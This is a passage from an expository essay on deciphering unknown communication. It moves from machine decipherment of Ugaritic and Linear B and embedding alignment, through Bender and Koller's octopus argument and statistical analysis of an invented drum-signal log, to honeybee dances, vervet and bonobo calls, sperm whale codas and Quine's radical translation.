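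Snyder and colleagues explain how a program could do something similar, using letters, endings and whole words to help identify one another. They invent a lost language much like English but written in numerals, with the words 15234, 1525 and 4352. The endings -34 and -5 both follow 152-, so we might guess that they are the English endings *-ed* and *-s*. Then 4352 begins with *des* and is presumably *desk*, which makes 2 *k*. The stem 152- is then one unknown letter followed by *sk*, which must be *ask*.

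Their program looked for the combination of letter matches and word matches that best fitted 7,386 distinct Ugaritic words to the Hebrew Bible. It matched 29 of the 30 letters correctly, compared with 22 for an earlier method. When a word had a Hebrew cognate (a word from the same ancestor), the program found it 60.4% of the time, compared with about 29% for the earlier method. But only 2,155 of the Ugaritic words had an identified Hebrew cognate, so the program correctly translated about 18% of the whole vocabulary.

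Snyder and colleagues also gave their model a lot of information to start with: Hebrew, a list of Hebrew prefixes and suffixes with their frequencies, and Ugaritic texts already divided into words. They left cases where the language family is unknown to future work.

*Neural Decipherment via Minimum-Cost Flow* (Luo, Cao and Barzilay, 2019) used a neural network and dropped the list of prefixes and suffixes. The program begins by treating every pairing of a lost word with a known word as equally likely. It trains the network to turn one word's spelling into the other's, then counts how many letters it would have to add, remove or change to complete each match. It chooses the set of mostly one-to-one matches that needs the fewest changes overall and uses them to train the network again.

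This raised the score for Ugaritic cognates to 65.9%. Luo and colleagues also tested the program on 919 Linear B words from a published list that gives their Greek equivalents, and it matched 84.7% correctly. They then cut the Greek list to 455 proper names, to imitate Ventris's use of place names. This left about half the Linear B words without a Greek equivalent, and accuracy fell to 67.3%.

The researchers told the program to look for Greek, so it did not repeat Ventris's discovery. They had also made the word list from a finished decipherment and removed the uncertain translations. Even with this help, the program depended heavily on built-in assumptions about how related languages differ. Its accuracy on Ugaritic fell from 65.9% to zero when Luo and colleagues removed the rule that letters should stay in roughly the same order, and to 8.6% when they removed the step that chose the best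 overall set of matches.

More recent work hasn't removed the need for a related language. *Rerouting Connection* (2025) points out that the two languages deciphered by programs both had known descendants, although Hebrew is strictly a relative of Ugaritic, not a descendant. It gives the lack of an accepted descendant as one reason the Indus signs remain unread. *Reasoning Over the Glyphs* (2025) tested large language models on problems in rare scripts that people still use, so the researchers could check the answers. Even so, the paper lists missing context and ambiguity among the difficulties with ancient scripts.

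Kele belongs to the large Bantu family, so the outsider could try using a tone-marked dictionary of another Bantu language in place of Hebrew, but drum signals contain very little to match against it. Two tones allow only 16 possible four-stroke words, compared with 810,000 possible four-letter words in a 30-letter alphabet, so a great many unrelated words would match by chance. Longer phrases give more strokes, but the dictionary might well contain a word for the moon without the phrase that drummers use for it.

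### Matching two languages by their shape

Another approach doesn't require the words of the two languages to resemble each other. A program reads a large amount of text in one language and gives each word a list of numbers, called an embedding, based on the words that appear around it. Words with similar uses get similar numbers. We can picture the vocabulary as a cloud of points, in which "moon" is close to "night" and far from "invoice".

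If speakers of two languages talk about much the same world, the two clouds may have nearly the same shape. The program then looks for a rotation that fits one cloud over the other. It proposes words whose points end up together as translations, without using any translated sentences. This method works only if the shape is fairly irregular. If three words were all equally far apart in both languages, there would be six equally good ways to match them.

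The approach works well for some languages and very badly for others. *On the Limitations of Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction* (Søgaard, Ruder and Vulić, 2018) tested a leading method of the time. The method found the right Spanish word for about 82% of the English words tried, but almost none of the right words in Estonian or Finnish. When the two sets of texts came from different subject areas, it could fail even for English and Spanish. Giving it the words spelled the same in both languages raised accuracy for Estonian and Finnish to roughly 30%.

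All of these problems would be worse for drum messages. Drummers announce deaths, hunts and visitors, while most English text is about other things. Their signals share no spellings with English, and the outsider may already have divided the strokes into the wrong units.

In *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication* (2022), Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues ask when a signal system could be translated without example translations, even though its users and English speakers talk about different things. They have sperm whales in mind, and define a correct translation as the one that a hypothetical mermaid fluent in both English and the whales' system would give. They assume that the whales' signals have already been turned into text, that the correct translator is among those the program can consider, and that the program can judge how plausible any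 English translation is.

The program then picks the translator that makes the translations most plausible overall. The paper illustrates this with two short passages. In one, a speaker has come back from the reef and saw many sea turtles there. In the other, the speaker has come back from the ocean basin, but the next line still mentions turtles at the reef. A language model assigns the first passage about 10,000 times the probability of the second. A translator that confused reefs with basins could still produce a plausible passage once, but it would produce more and more odd passages as it translated more text.

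To work out how much text this takes, Goldwasser and colleagues prove results for two very simplified kinds of language. In one, every sentence states a relation between two things, such as which animal eats which. In their example, the three Welsh sentences are *bwytaodd siarc siarc*, *bwytaodd eog bennog* and *bwytaodd siarc eog*, and the English sentences include "sharks eat salmon", "salmon eat herring" and "sharks eat sharks". *Bwytaodd* is in every Welsh sentence, so it probably means "eat". Only *siarc* appears twice in one sentence, so it should be "shark". That makes *eog* "salmon" and *bennog* "herring". The reader can work this out without a Welsh speaker, but has to know which animals eat which.

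For languages of this kind, the share of wrong translations is, with at least 99% probability, no more than a constant times

log n / (α²d) + (1/α) × √(r log n / m)

English sentences can mention n things, and sentences in the unknown language can mention r. Each thing is related to d others on average, and m is the number of sentences collected. The parameter α measures how closely the two languages match in which relations hold, from 0 for no connection to 1 for a full match.

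The second part of the formula shrinks as the outsider collects more sentences, but the first part doesn't. If sharks and salmon had the same pattern of relations, the outsider couldn't tell them apart, even with more text. The first part shrinks only when the two sides agree more or when each thing has more relations to others. Richer systems should therefore be easier to translate than simple ones. Goldwasser and colleagues saw the same tendency in tests on small artificial languages with up to nine things to translate.

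For a drum system of realistic size, the theorem gives an outsider no reason to expect translation to succeed. Suppose that drummers can mention 200 things and English speakers 1,000, that one in ten of the possible relations holds, and that α is one half. With the constants from the full theorem and unlimited drumming, the upper limit on the error is about 110, even though an error of 1 would already mean that every translation was wrong. This doesn't show that translation would fail, because the limit is cautious.

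The other simplified language has no internal structure. The outsider can still rule out some translators, because some messages are nonsense in any language and a good translator should never produce them. The error then depends on how many bits it takes to describe the translator, compared with the number of different messages. A list of 200 unrelated phrases and their meanings takes about 1,245 bits, which is much too long for the guarantee to be useful. The outsider would have a better chance if drummers combined their phrases freely into a huge number of messages. The Bulu have few regular messages, so they would be close to the worst case.

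Some of the best recent results come from artificial systems. Programs that turn passages of text into embeddings use different numbers for the same passage. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a system to translate one program's embeddings into another's without ever showing it the same passage in both forms. Its output was often very close to the correct embedding, with a similarity of up to 0.92 on a scale where 1 means the two point in the same direction.

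This is good evidence that two separately built systems can have nearly the same shape. But both programs had learned from enormous amounts of human writing, much of it in the same language and on the same subjects, so they had about as much common ground, in Goldwasser and colleagues' sense, as two systems could have. *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication* (2025) studies a harder case, the codes that artificial agents develop among themselves.

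### The octopus on the cable

All these methods rely on something besides the signals, such as a related language or a sense of what is plausible. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) that this is unavoidable, because nobody can learn meaning from the form of a language alone. They illustrated this with a variation on the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room.

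Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is extremely good at spotting patterns and eventually learns to predict how B will reply to A. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

For a while A notices nothing. Then A builds a catapult for coconuts and asks B for advice. Later a bear attacks A, who asks how to fight it off with some sticks. Bender and Koller think the octopus will fail here, because it has never connected "coconut", "rope" or "bear" with anything outside the messages. They define meaning as the relation between a piece of language and what the speaker intends to communicate, which is usually about something in the world. The messages on the cable contain only the language.

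Failing to help with the bear is weak evidence that the octopus doesn't understand English. Anders Søgaard, a computer scientist who rejects the argument, points out that plenty of English speakers couldn't design a coconut catapult either, and that language models already give decent advice on such things. But Bender and Koller's main point, which doesn't depend on the bear, is that someone could know everything about how "coconut" relates to other words and still not know which objects are coconuts.

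Søgaard replies that the relations between words may be enough to identify the objects. He imagines a radio that receives talk programmes and has a one-pixel camera. From the way people use colour words, the radio learns to arrange the words by similarity, with "violet" closer to "purple" than to "yellow". The camera lets it arrange the colours themselves in the same way. If the two arrangements have the same irregular shape, they line up well in only one way, so the radio can match each word to its colour without anyone pointing.

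He also tried a version of this with real systems, a language model trained only on text and a vision model trained on pictures. He used a few pairs of words and images to map one set of embeddings onto the other, then tested the mapping on new images. For 68% of them, the right word was among the nearest 100 out of 79,059, compared with about 0.1% by chance. Larger language models did better.

The result is impressive, but it falls short of what the argument requires. The mapping used some known pairs, so somebody had in effect pointed at a few objects and named them. Søgaard accepts that this is weak supervision, but expects it to prove unnecessary. Coming within 100 words is also much weaker than knowing what a word refers to.

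The radio also has a camera, while the octopus has only the cable. Søgaard's reply answers Bender and Koller on their own terms only if the learner has a second source of structure, even one that nobody has matched to the words. That structure must also be close enough to the language, and irregular enough, that only one match fits. Bender and Koller's argument works only if the learner has no such source and meaning is more than relations among words, since most people on both sides agree that text can teach those relations.

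The outsider is better off than the octopus because they are human and already know that people mourn their dead, go hunting and see the moon. Søgaard also points out that even someone who only receives messages may share something with the sender, such as the time of day. A word that appears only before noon may well mean "morning". An outsider whose recordings include the time of day has this advantage before looking at anyone's behaviour. But they lack a large enough body of varied messages to give the drumming a distinctive shape.

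In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) ask whether a learner could work out which expressions mean the same thing, a more modest goal than connecting words to objects. They give the learner more help than ordinary text would by letting it ask whether two expressions are equal in a given context, much as a programmer might write a line of code to check that two values match.

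The learner can succeed if each expression has the same value in every context. To represent an expression, it goes through all possible expressions in a fixed order and uses the first one equal to it, so expressions with the same meaning get the same representation. But Merrill and colleagues show that if an expression's value can change with context, as a variable's can in a computer program, then for some languages no procedure will always work, however long it runs.

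This result concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show that actual human languages are this difficult. But it depends on phrases whose reference changes with context, and drum messages have these. In the Kele announcement about the missionary, "tomorrow" refers to a different day each time someone drums it, and "his house" depends on who has just been named. The outsider can't even ask whether two phrases are equal, and would have to infer it from drummers' use of one phrase where another might have worked.

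## Adding what people do before and after a signal

The outsider can also use the log. The simplest method is to pick a recurring phrase, count what comes before and after it, and then check whether the pattern holds for messages left out of the count.

### A hundred drummings

Suppose that two phrases, A and B, turn up a hundred times between them. For each occasion, the outsider notes whether the river had risen since the day before and whether people went down to it within the next hour. These numbers are invented:

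| Phrase | Had the river risen? | Drummings | People then went to the river |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 32 | 31 |
| A | No | 8 | 5 |
| B | Yes | 6 | 5 |
| B | No | 54 | 7 |

The river had risen before 32 of the 40 drummings of A, so the probability of a risen river, given A, is 0.8. It had risen before 6 of the 60 drummings of B, so the probability given B is 0.1. People went to the river after 36 of the 40 drummings of A (0.9) but only 12 of the 60 drummings of B (0.2).

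Mutual information puts a single number on each of these links. It is the amount by which knowing the phrase, S, reduces our uncertainty about an event, X:

I(S; X) = H(X) − H(X|S)

Here H(X) is the entropy of the event and H(X|S) is the entropy that remains once we know the phrase. The river had risen on 38 of the 100 occasions, which gives an entropy of 0.96 bits. The split after A is 80:20, which has an entropy of 0.72 bits, and the split after B is 90:10, which has 0.47. Weighting these by how often each phrase occurs gives 0.4 × 0.72 + 0.6 × 0.47, or 0.57 bits. The phrase therefore carries 0.96 − 0.57 = 0.39 bits about the river. The same calculation for people's movements gives 1.00 − 0.62 = 0.38 bits. If the outsider shuffled the phrases at random among the hundred occasions, the result would be below 0.01 bits when averaged over many shuffles, so neither result is likely to be due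 to chance.

A real log would have far more columns than this table. Someone who compares 200 phrases with 300 kinds of event is testing 60,000 pairs, and about 60 of them would pass a one-in-a-thousand test by chance, so the outsider needs to check any pattern against new cases. In the table, the rule "people go to the river after A and not after B" is right 84 times, while always guessing that they stay away would be right 52 times. If the rule does about as well on the next hundred drummings, the pattern is probably real.

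The log also has to include days when nobody drummed. If the river rose on 300 of those days, A would be less likely to be a flood warning, but the table would not show this.

The totals also don't show that people were responding to the drum. When the river had risen, nearly everyone went down to it whichever phrase they heard, and they may have gone because they saw the water. In the other two rows, when the river had not risen, people went after 5 of the 8 As but only 7 of the 54 Bs. Chance alone would produce a difference this large in the same direction about once in 200 tries. So the drumming probably affected whether people went, or something missing from the log, such as an order carried by a runner, led to both the drumming and the walk.

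### Three readings of the same table

Phrase A might mean "the river is rising", "bring the canoes" or "the chief calls you to the river". Suppose the villagers haul their canoes to higher ground whenever the water rises, and the chief always comes down to supervise. Then all three readings predict high water before the drumming and people on the bank afterwards.

The exceptions don't help much, because each reading can explain them. On the eight occasions when the river hadn't risen, the drummer may have had news from upstream, someone may have needed the canoes for a journey, or the chief may have wanted people for another reason. On the four occasions when nobody came, people may have known already, disobeyed, or had the chief's permission to stay away. If each row of the table has the same probability under all three readings, the counts can't favour any of them, and the outsider will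 still prefer whichever reading seemed most likely at the start.

To tell the readings apart, the outsider needs occasions when one circumstance occurs without the other. If the river rises while the canoes are already on high ground, "the river is rising" predicts drumming and "bring the canoes" predicts silence. If one in twenty uses of the phrase came with such an occasion, forty uses would include two on average, with a 13% chance of including none. Years of recordings would include more, unless village habits are so regular that the circumstances always occur together.

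In a simple enough system, the phrase may be both a report and a command, so more data may not settle which it is. In *Convention* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis described signalling as a game between a sender and a receiver who want the same outcome. Here, only the drummer can see whether the water is rising. He beats A or B, and the villagers either haul up the canoes or leave them. Everyone does well if the canoes come up when the water rises and stay put when it doesn't.

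Two arrangements work every time. The drummer can beat A for rising water and B for steady water, and the villagers haul up their canoes when they hear A. Or the drummer and the villagers can both swap the two phrases. Neither phrase suits rising water better than the other, so what each phrase means depends on which arrangement the village has settled into. In either arrangement, the phrase for rising water matches the river's state and the villagers' action equally closely, so "the river is rising" and "haul up the canoes" are both fair translations.

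Lewis thought that the difference depends on who has room to decide. If the drummer always beats A when the water rises, and the villagers judge for themselves what to do about it, A is more like a report. If the drummer does the judging and the villagers simply act, it is more like an order. An outsider could look for this. If people with canoes run to the bank after A while people with low-lying gardens run to their gardens, A probably informs them about the river. If neither side has any discretion, there may be nothing further to find out. (Quine's more general argument, about whole languages, comes in the next section.)

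When drummers recombine phrases, an outsider has more evidence of what each phrase means. If A also turns up in messages about fishing, travel and a drowned goat, and people respond to these in quite different ways, A is more likely to name the river than to tell people to go somewhere. Kele drummers recombined old phrases, while Bulu drummers had a dozen or so regular messages and so were closer to Lewis's game.

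### Messages that leave little in the log

Flood warnings are among the easiest messages to study this way, because the cause and the response are both visible within an hour or so. A message about a death in a distant village has no visible cause in the log, and its effect may be a conversation, or a journey three days later. The outsider could search a longer period for a response, but that period would also contain more unrelated events. The mutual information between the message and that day's events might be close to zero even though every listener understood it.

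Ritual formulas have the opposite problem. If drummers beat the same twenty phrases at every funeral and at no other time, an outsider can easily use the log to link them to funerals. But all twenty phrases have the same record, so the outsider can't tell which of them names the dead man and which tells people to bring food. The outsider would translate the Bulu announcement that someone folds hands on breast simply as "funeral".

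Deception is hard to detect because a successful lie produces the same response as the truth. A drummer might announce an important visitor just to get the road swept. The outsider's log would show drumming, sweeping and no visitor, as it would if a real visitor had changed his mind. People would stop sweeping if such lies became too common, so the outsider may still work out what the message usually means while missing that this one was a trick.

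People don't act on some signals, including praise, gossip, greetings and jokes. A man who understands that the drummer is mocking him with a proverb may walk on as if he hadn't heard, and a man who doesn't understand may do the same. Among the Mbole, the cyclist who ignored the request for a gift was already riding away when the drum insulted him, so his riding away doesn't show that he understood the insult.

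This also depends on what the outsider thought worth writing down. Wolfram raises a similar worry about animals in *A New Kind of Science*. Dogs presumably sense detailed patterns of smells, and dolphins detailed patterns of moving water, and we would hardly recognise a description in those terms. Villagers and outsiders share the same senses, but an outsider who logs rivers and visitors might still not record who owes whom a pig.

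### Correlation without communication

Wolfram also makes a more basic objection. Correlations between what a sender does and what a receiver does are not enough to show communication, because things affect other things throughout nature. It is also not enough for a signal to reflect what happened to the sender. A drum's sound reflects the pattern in which it was struck, but nobody would say that the drum is communicating.

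Frogs near the village may well call more loudly when the river rises. Someone who recorded their calls in the log would find that the calling predicts people going to the river, perhaps as well as phrase A does. But the frogs and the villagers are both responding to the water, and the villagers aren't obeying the frogs.

For drumming to be communication, the drumming itself has to affect listeners. Rorot (2025), in *Scale-Free Communication*, examined how biologists use the word "communication" across a collection of more than a million articles, and concluded that it describes a causal structure with a sender, a receiver and a signal. The outsider can find hints about causes in the log, such as the eight drummings of A without high water. An experimenter can produce the signal without its usual cause and watch what happens, as biologists have done with several animals.

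### The bees that von Frisch misread

Karl von Frisch began studying honeybee dances in Munich in 1919. He put a dish of sugar water in a courtyard, close to a hive with glass sides. When a bee returned from the dish, it danced in circles, and other bees then flew out to look for the dish. Bees that came home with pollen often did a different dance, wagging their tails. In 1923 he published his conclusion that round dances signal nectar and waggle dances signal pollen.

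He was wrong, and Seeley explains why in *How Karl von Frisch deciphered the waggle dance*. The sugar water he observed was always near the hive and the pollen was usually far away, so the type of food and its distance went together. He had even seen bees without pollen do the waggle dance but, like the outsider with three readings of phrase A, he found a way to explain the exceptions: he assumed the bees had already scraped their pollen off.

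The mistake lasted two decades. In 1944 von Frisch's colleague Ruth Beutler was feeding bees syrup 500 metres from their hive and wanted to recruit others to a dish 10 metres from the hive. On his advice, she put the same scented syrup in both places, expecting the returning bees to do round dances that would send others searching near the hive. Nearly all the recruits went to the far dish instead. Von Frisch and Beutler then set up identical feeders 10 and 250 metres from the hive, in the same direction, and watched five marked bees from each. The bees from the near feeder did round dances and those from the far feeder did waggle dances, although all ten were carrying the same food.

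After that he soon worked out the code. The longer the waggling part of the dance lasts, the farther away the food is. The angle between the waggle run and straight up on the comb matches the angle between the food and the sun's compass direction, so a bee that waggles 40 degrees to the right of vertical has found food 40 degrees to the right of the sun. His two "words" later turned out to be one, because slow-motion video revealed a waggle in every recruitment dance, including those for nearby food. In an experiment that Seeley describes, two feeders stood 20 metres from the hive in opposite directions. One held a richer solution, which produced livelier dances, and 70% of the recruits arrived there. The researchers had sealed the dancers' scent glands, so the bees couldn't have marked the richer feeder more strongly with scent.

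But the fact that scientists can read directions in the dance doesn't show that bees use them. From the late 1960s, Adrian Wenner and his colleagues argued that recruits find food by its smell, which clings to the dancer and drifts on the wind, and that the directions in the dance might have no effect on bees. Von Frisch's observations couldn't exclude this, because a dancer who has been to a feeder normally carries the feeder's smell and also dances its location.

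James Gould separated the two in the 1970s by making dancers point to places they had never visited. Bees in a dark hive dance relative to gravity, but if they can see a bright lamp, they treat it as the sun and dance relative to it. Gould painted over the dancers' three simple eyes, which made them much less sensitive to light. He then used a lamp bright enough for the other bees to notice but too dim for the dancers. The dancers kept using the vertical, while the bees following them measured the angle from the lamp. When Gould moved the lamp, recruits turned up at a different feeding station, in the direction predicted from the lamp's new position. The food smelled the same and the dancers had been nowhere new, so the direction must have come from the dance.

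*The flight paths of honeybees recruited by the waggle dance* (Riley, Greggers and colleagues, 2005) then tracked recruits by radar, using tiny tags fitted as the bees left the hive. The bees flew more or less straight to the neighbourhood of the food and then began to search. The researchers carried some bees up to about 250 metres away before releasing them. These bees ended up in the wrong place because they flew the course they would have needed from the hive, which a bee following a smell would have had no reason to do.

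Even the first reading of the bees' dance was incomplete. A review of later radar work, *Navigation and dance communication in honeybees* (2023), describes an experiment with food 388 metres from the hive and five other release sites. Wherever they started, dance followers first flew a course based on the dance and then searched towards the food's real location. They apparently combined the directions with their own memory of the landscape. The directions are also not very precise. In *Honeybees express foodward flight vectors after a detour* (2025), Hadjitofi, Messerich and colleagues sent bees through tunnels that took them off course. When the bees came out, they turned towards the food correctly on average, but individual bees scattered widely around the right bearing.

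The outsider could have watched as carefully as von Frisch did between 1919 and 1944 and made the same mistake. To discover it, they would have had to wait until nectar happened to be far away and pollen near.

### Playing alarm calls to monkeys

People have played recorded calls to animals almost since sound recording began. According to *Bioacoustic Field Research*, Richard Garner recorded capuchin and rhesus monkeys on an early phonograph in 1890 and played the calls to other monkeys in zoos in Washington and New York. The experiment that made playback famous used wild vervet monkeys in Kenya's Amboseli National Park.

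Vervets give different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes, and other vervets respond differently to each call. But the listeners might be responding to the sight of the leopard, just as the villagers might be responding to the river. So Seyfarth, Cheney and Marler (1980), in *Monkey responses to three different alarm calls*, hid a loudspeaker and played recorded alarms when no predator was around. They did this 88 times, filming the monkeys for ten seconds before and after each call. They used long and short versions of the calls, and in one set of trials they evened out the loudness, in case the monkeys were only responding to how alarmed the caller sounded.

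For monkeys on the ground, these are the numbers of trials in which at least one animal did each thing:

| Call played | Trials | Ran into a tree | Ran into cover | Looked up | Looked down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leopard | 19 | 8 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Eagle | 14 | 2 | 6 | 7 | 4 |
| Snake | 19 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 14 |

The monkeys clearly responded to the type of call, since they had no other way to know which predator to expect. This is much better evidence than the outsider's five trips to a river that hadn't risen.

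The table doesn't show that most monkeys ran for the trees, because one runner was enough to count and each group that heard a call had at least five animals. If each of five monkeys had only a 10% chance of running, independently of the others, at least one would run in 41% of trials. For leopard calls, at least one ran in 8 of 19 trials, or 42%.

Ducheminsky (2013), in *Alarm calls of vervet monkeys*, repeated the playbacks in South Africa and counted individual animals. Of 154 monkeys, 22 escaped in a way that suited the predator, 18 escaped in a way that didn't, and 114 did neither. The most common response was to look towards the loudspeaker. Ducheminsky suggests that group size may explain the difference from Amboseli. The South African groups had around 40 members, almost twice as many as the Amboseli groups, and were more spread out. Monkeys were less likely to take evasive action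 when the call was farther away. An animal that hears a distant alarm has reason to find out more before running.

The calls are also less specific than they first seemed. In *Vervets revisited* (2015), Price, Wadewitz and colleagues, including Cheney and Seyfarth, measured the sounds of 235 alarm calls from females. Using only these measurements, a statistical procedure assigned 98.7% of the calls to the right predator. When the researchers added similar-sounding calls that females give during fights, accuracy fell to 71.4%, though leopard calls stayed distinct. The "chutter" for snakes also occurs in fights between groups, and the call for eagles also occurs in fights within a group.

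The same could happen to the outsider. If the log records floods carefully but rarely records quarrels, phrase A may look like a word for floods even though drummers also use it in quarrels.

### The case against treating calls as a code

*Monkey responses to three different alarm calls* described the calls as rudimentary semantic signals, meaning that they stand for things in the world. *Aping Language* (2021), a critical history of this research, recounts that people took the calls for something like our words for predators and hoped they would help explain how language evolved.

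Critics think this approach wrongly assumes a code model, in which a caller puts information into a signal and a listener takes it out. Michael Owren and Drew Rendall proposed instead that calls act directly on a listener's attention and emotions. A sudden, harsh sound startles a monkey, much as it would startle us, and the monkey learns from experience what usually comes next. On this account, the sound of a call matters because of its effect on the nervous system, and the call contains no message to decode.

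Several findings support them. Ducheminsky notes that the sounds of calls are less arbitrary than people first thought, since harsh, low sounds tend to go with aggression across many species. Primates also have little ability to change the form of their calls. Price and colleagues describe the acoustic structure as largely innate, with only marginal differences between male barks in eastern and southern Africa. They suggest that a snake and a rival group might produce the same chutter because both put a monkey in a similar state, partly averse and partly aggressive. Snowdon reports that after four decades of looking, researchers have found clear evidence of predator-specific alarms in only a small number of other species.

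Many biologists have settled for the weaker claim that the calls are functionally referential. Under Price and colleagues' definition, a particular kind of event must reliably produce the call, and the call must bring about the same response as the event even without other signs of it in the surroundings. Neither condition depends on what the caller intends. Only the leopard call clearly meets the first condition. It also remains unclear whether an eagle alarm stands for a bird of prey, a way of escaping from one, or both, which is an instance of Lewis's problem.

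The critics are persuasive about callers but less so about listeners. Fischer, who worked on the 2015 analysis, looked back on the vervet study after forty years and concluded that primate calls have less in common with speech than many scholars had hoped. But listeners can still get information from a sound by learning what usually follows it. If the vervets had responded only to the general alarm in the caller's voice, they wouldn't have looked up for one call and down for another when the researchers had controlled for the calls' length and loudness.

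Drummers, by contrast, learn their phrases, and neighbouring villages use different ones. The critics' objection therefore has little force against drumming as a whole, but it could still apply to a particular message. Loud, fast drumming may alarm people whatever phrase it contains, so an outsider who saw them run would want to know whether the same phrase played softly would have had the same effect.

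### What observation alone has found in apes and whales

Playback is slow, and one recent study went back to using only recordings and a log, which is what the outsider has. In *Extensive compositionality in the vocal system of bonobos*, Berthet, Surbeck and Townsend (2025) studied wild bonobos in the Democratic Republic of Congo. Berthet recorded 400 hours of sound (Zimmer, 2025, The New York Times), and the analysis used 700 recordings of calls (Scientific American, *Bonobos’ Complex Calls Share an Extraordinary Trait with Human Language*).

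For each call, the researchers noted about 300 features of the situation, including what the animals did in the next two minutes. Harvard Gazette's *Turns out bonobos talk a lot like humans* (2025) explains that the researchers allowed for a call to be an order, an announcement of what the caller was about to do, an expression of how it felt or a comment on something outside the caller. This meant they didn't have to decide in advance whether a call was a report or a command.

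They then placed each type of call in a space of meanings, where calls from similar situations lie close together. This works like a word embedding, but uses events instead of neighbouring words. Next they looked at pairs of calls. In ScienceAlert's *Bonobo communication reveals a stunning kinship to human speech*, the researchers list three conditions for saying that a pair combines the meanings of its parts. The two calls must differ in meaning, the pair must mean something different from either call, and the pair's meaning must come from the meanings of the two calls.

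Some combinations add the meanings of their parts, as in "wooden drum", which is both wooden and a drum. In others, one part changes the meaning of the other, as in "fake drum", which isn't a drum. Berthet and colleagues report that every type of bonobo call occurs in at least one meaningful combination, and that three combinations are of the second kind. Previous work had suggested that animals had no combinations like these.

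This is encouraging for the outsider, but "meaning" here refers only to the situations in which a call occurs. The method can show that bonobos use a pair of calls in different circumstances from the individual calls, but not that a listening bonobo works out the pair's meaning from its parts. An expert consulted by Science Media Centre Spain thought the finding would be fundamentally important if valid, but called the evidence "quite indirect and sketchy". A sceptic in Scientific American said he would find it challenging if researchers did the same work on bacteria and found nothing. His objection is reasonable, because this result needs the same sort of comparison as the Indus signs did.

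A playback experiment can test a single combination more directly. Chimpanzees sometimes combine an "alarm-huu" with a "waa-bark", and Townsend's group suspected that the pair was a snake alarm. Zimmer reports that when a loudspeaker played either call alone, chimpanzees glanced over for only a few seconds. When it played both, some leaped into a tree, as apes typically do when a snake is nearby. Researchers can quickly find many candidate pairs by observation, then test the most interesting ones with playback.

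In other cases, researchers know a good deal about the structure of the signals but much less about what they convey. Chimpanzees also drum on tree roots to communicate over long distances. Western chimpanzees space their beats evenly, while eastern ones alternate long and short pauses, according to the short summary in *Chimpanzee drumming may give clues to the roots of rhythm* (CLÉiRIGh, 2025). An outsider with good recordings could tell the two populations apart by ear, much as one recognises an accent, but the difference in rhythm doesn't reveal what any particular burst of drumming was about.

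Sperm whales, the animals that Goldwasser and colleagues had in mind, exchange short patterns of clicks called codas. In *Contextual and combinatorial structure in sperm whale vocalisations* (2024), Pratyusha Sharma and colleagues analysed 8,719 codas from one clan in the eastern Caribbean. They sorted the codas into 18 rhythms and 5 tempos, and found that whales also stretch or shorten a coda gradually over several repetitions and sometimes add an extra click. These variations allow for many distinct signals. But the whales spend most of their time out of sight, so there is often little record of what happened before and after each coda.

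## Choosing between translations that fit the same evidence

Suppose the outsider compiles a dictionary that fits every recording and every line of the log. Someone else, working separately from the same material, might produce a different dictionary that fits just as well. Philosophers have argued for more than sixty years about how to choose between two such translations and whether either has to be the right one.

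### Quine's linguist

In 1960 the American philosopher W. V. Quine imagined a linguist living among people whose language no foreigner has ever learned. The linguist has no interpreter and knows no related language, so must work from what people say and do and what is going on around them. Quine called this radical translation. The linguist is in nearly the same position as the outsider, but can ask questions.

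A rabbit runs past and someone says "gavagai". A linguist guesses that this means "rabbit", and tests the guess by asking "Gavagai?" in different situations to see whether people agree. The linguist therefore needs to know which reply means yes. If people usually answer "evet" or "yok", the linguist can repeat their own remarks back to them. People mostly agree with what they have just said, so the more common answer is probably yes.

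Quine defined the stimulus meaning of a sentence, for a particular speaker, as everything that would prompt the speaker to agree to it, paired with everything that would prompt them to disagree. If someone says no to "Gavagai?", then sees a rabbit and says yes, the sight of the rabbit prompted the yes. But people might agree all day that somebody is away tracking a giraffe, whatever they were looking at.

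Asking matters because a record of what people say doesn't show what else they would have agreed to. Suppose three sentences mean "animal", "white" and "rabbit". People say one thing at a time, so the record would list separate occasions for each. It wouldn't show that a person who said "rabbit" would also have agreed to "animal". Quine (1992), in *Pursuit of Truth*, compares asking to experimental physics and mere watching to astronomy. The outsider, like the astronomer, can only watch. If drummers announce a leopard on one day and danger on another, an outsider can't tell from the log whether the phrase for danger covers leopards.

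Quine at first hoped to match sentences that had the same stimulus meaning for the speaker and the linguist. He later gave this up because two people share no nerve endings, and he relied on empathy instead. Linguists imagine themselves in the speaker's place and consider what they would say. So even the translation "there's a rabbit" assumes that the speaker notices roughly what we would.

The linguist can translate sentences about things that everyone present can see, and can also find the words for "not", "and" and "or". For instance, if people agree to a compound sentence exactly when they agree to both of its parts, the joining word is "and". To go further, the linguist has to cut sentences into words and guess what each one stands for. These guesses, which Quine called analytical hypotheses, let the linguist translate sentences with no direct link to anything in view, such as those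 about ancestors or debts.

If a linguist hears "gavagai" when a rabbit appears, pointing can't show whether the word stands for a rabbit, an attached part of a rabbit or a brief stage in a rabbit's life, because all three are present at once. The linguist could ask, "Is this the same gavagai as that one?", but the question relies on a translation of "is the same as". The linguist could keep the guess that "gavagai" stands for rabbit stages by translating those words as "is a stage of the same animal as" instead, which would also explain a yes.

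Quine concluded that two linguists could write translation manuals that both fit everything speakers do, and would do in any circumstances, yet give incompatible translations of many sentences. In *Pursuit of Truth* he points out that "gavagai" isn't an example of this, because it can be translated as a whole sentence and only what the word refers to is unsettled. He also admits that nobody is likely to produce a real example, since nobody will carry out a successful radical translation of the same language twice.

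### Too little evidence, or nothing to find out

Scientists can rarely prove that only one theory fits their observations, and Quine thought this was true of physics as a whole. He made a stronger claim about translation, arguing that when two translation manuals fit all possible behaviour, there is no fact about which one is right.

The extra step depends on his view that meaning consists only of what people can learn from each other's behaviour in observable situations. We all learned our first language by watching and listening to other people and having them correct us. Whatever else goes on in our heads makes no difference to how well we speak the language.

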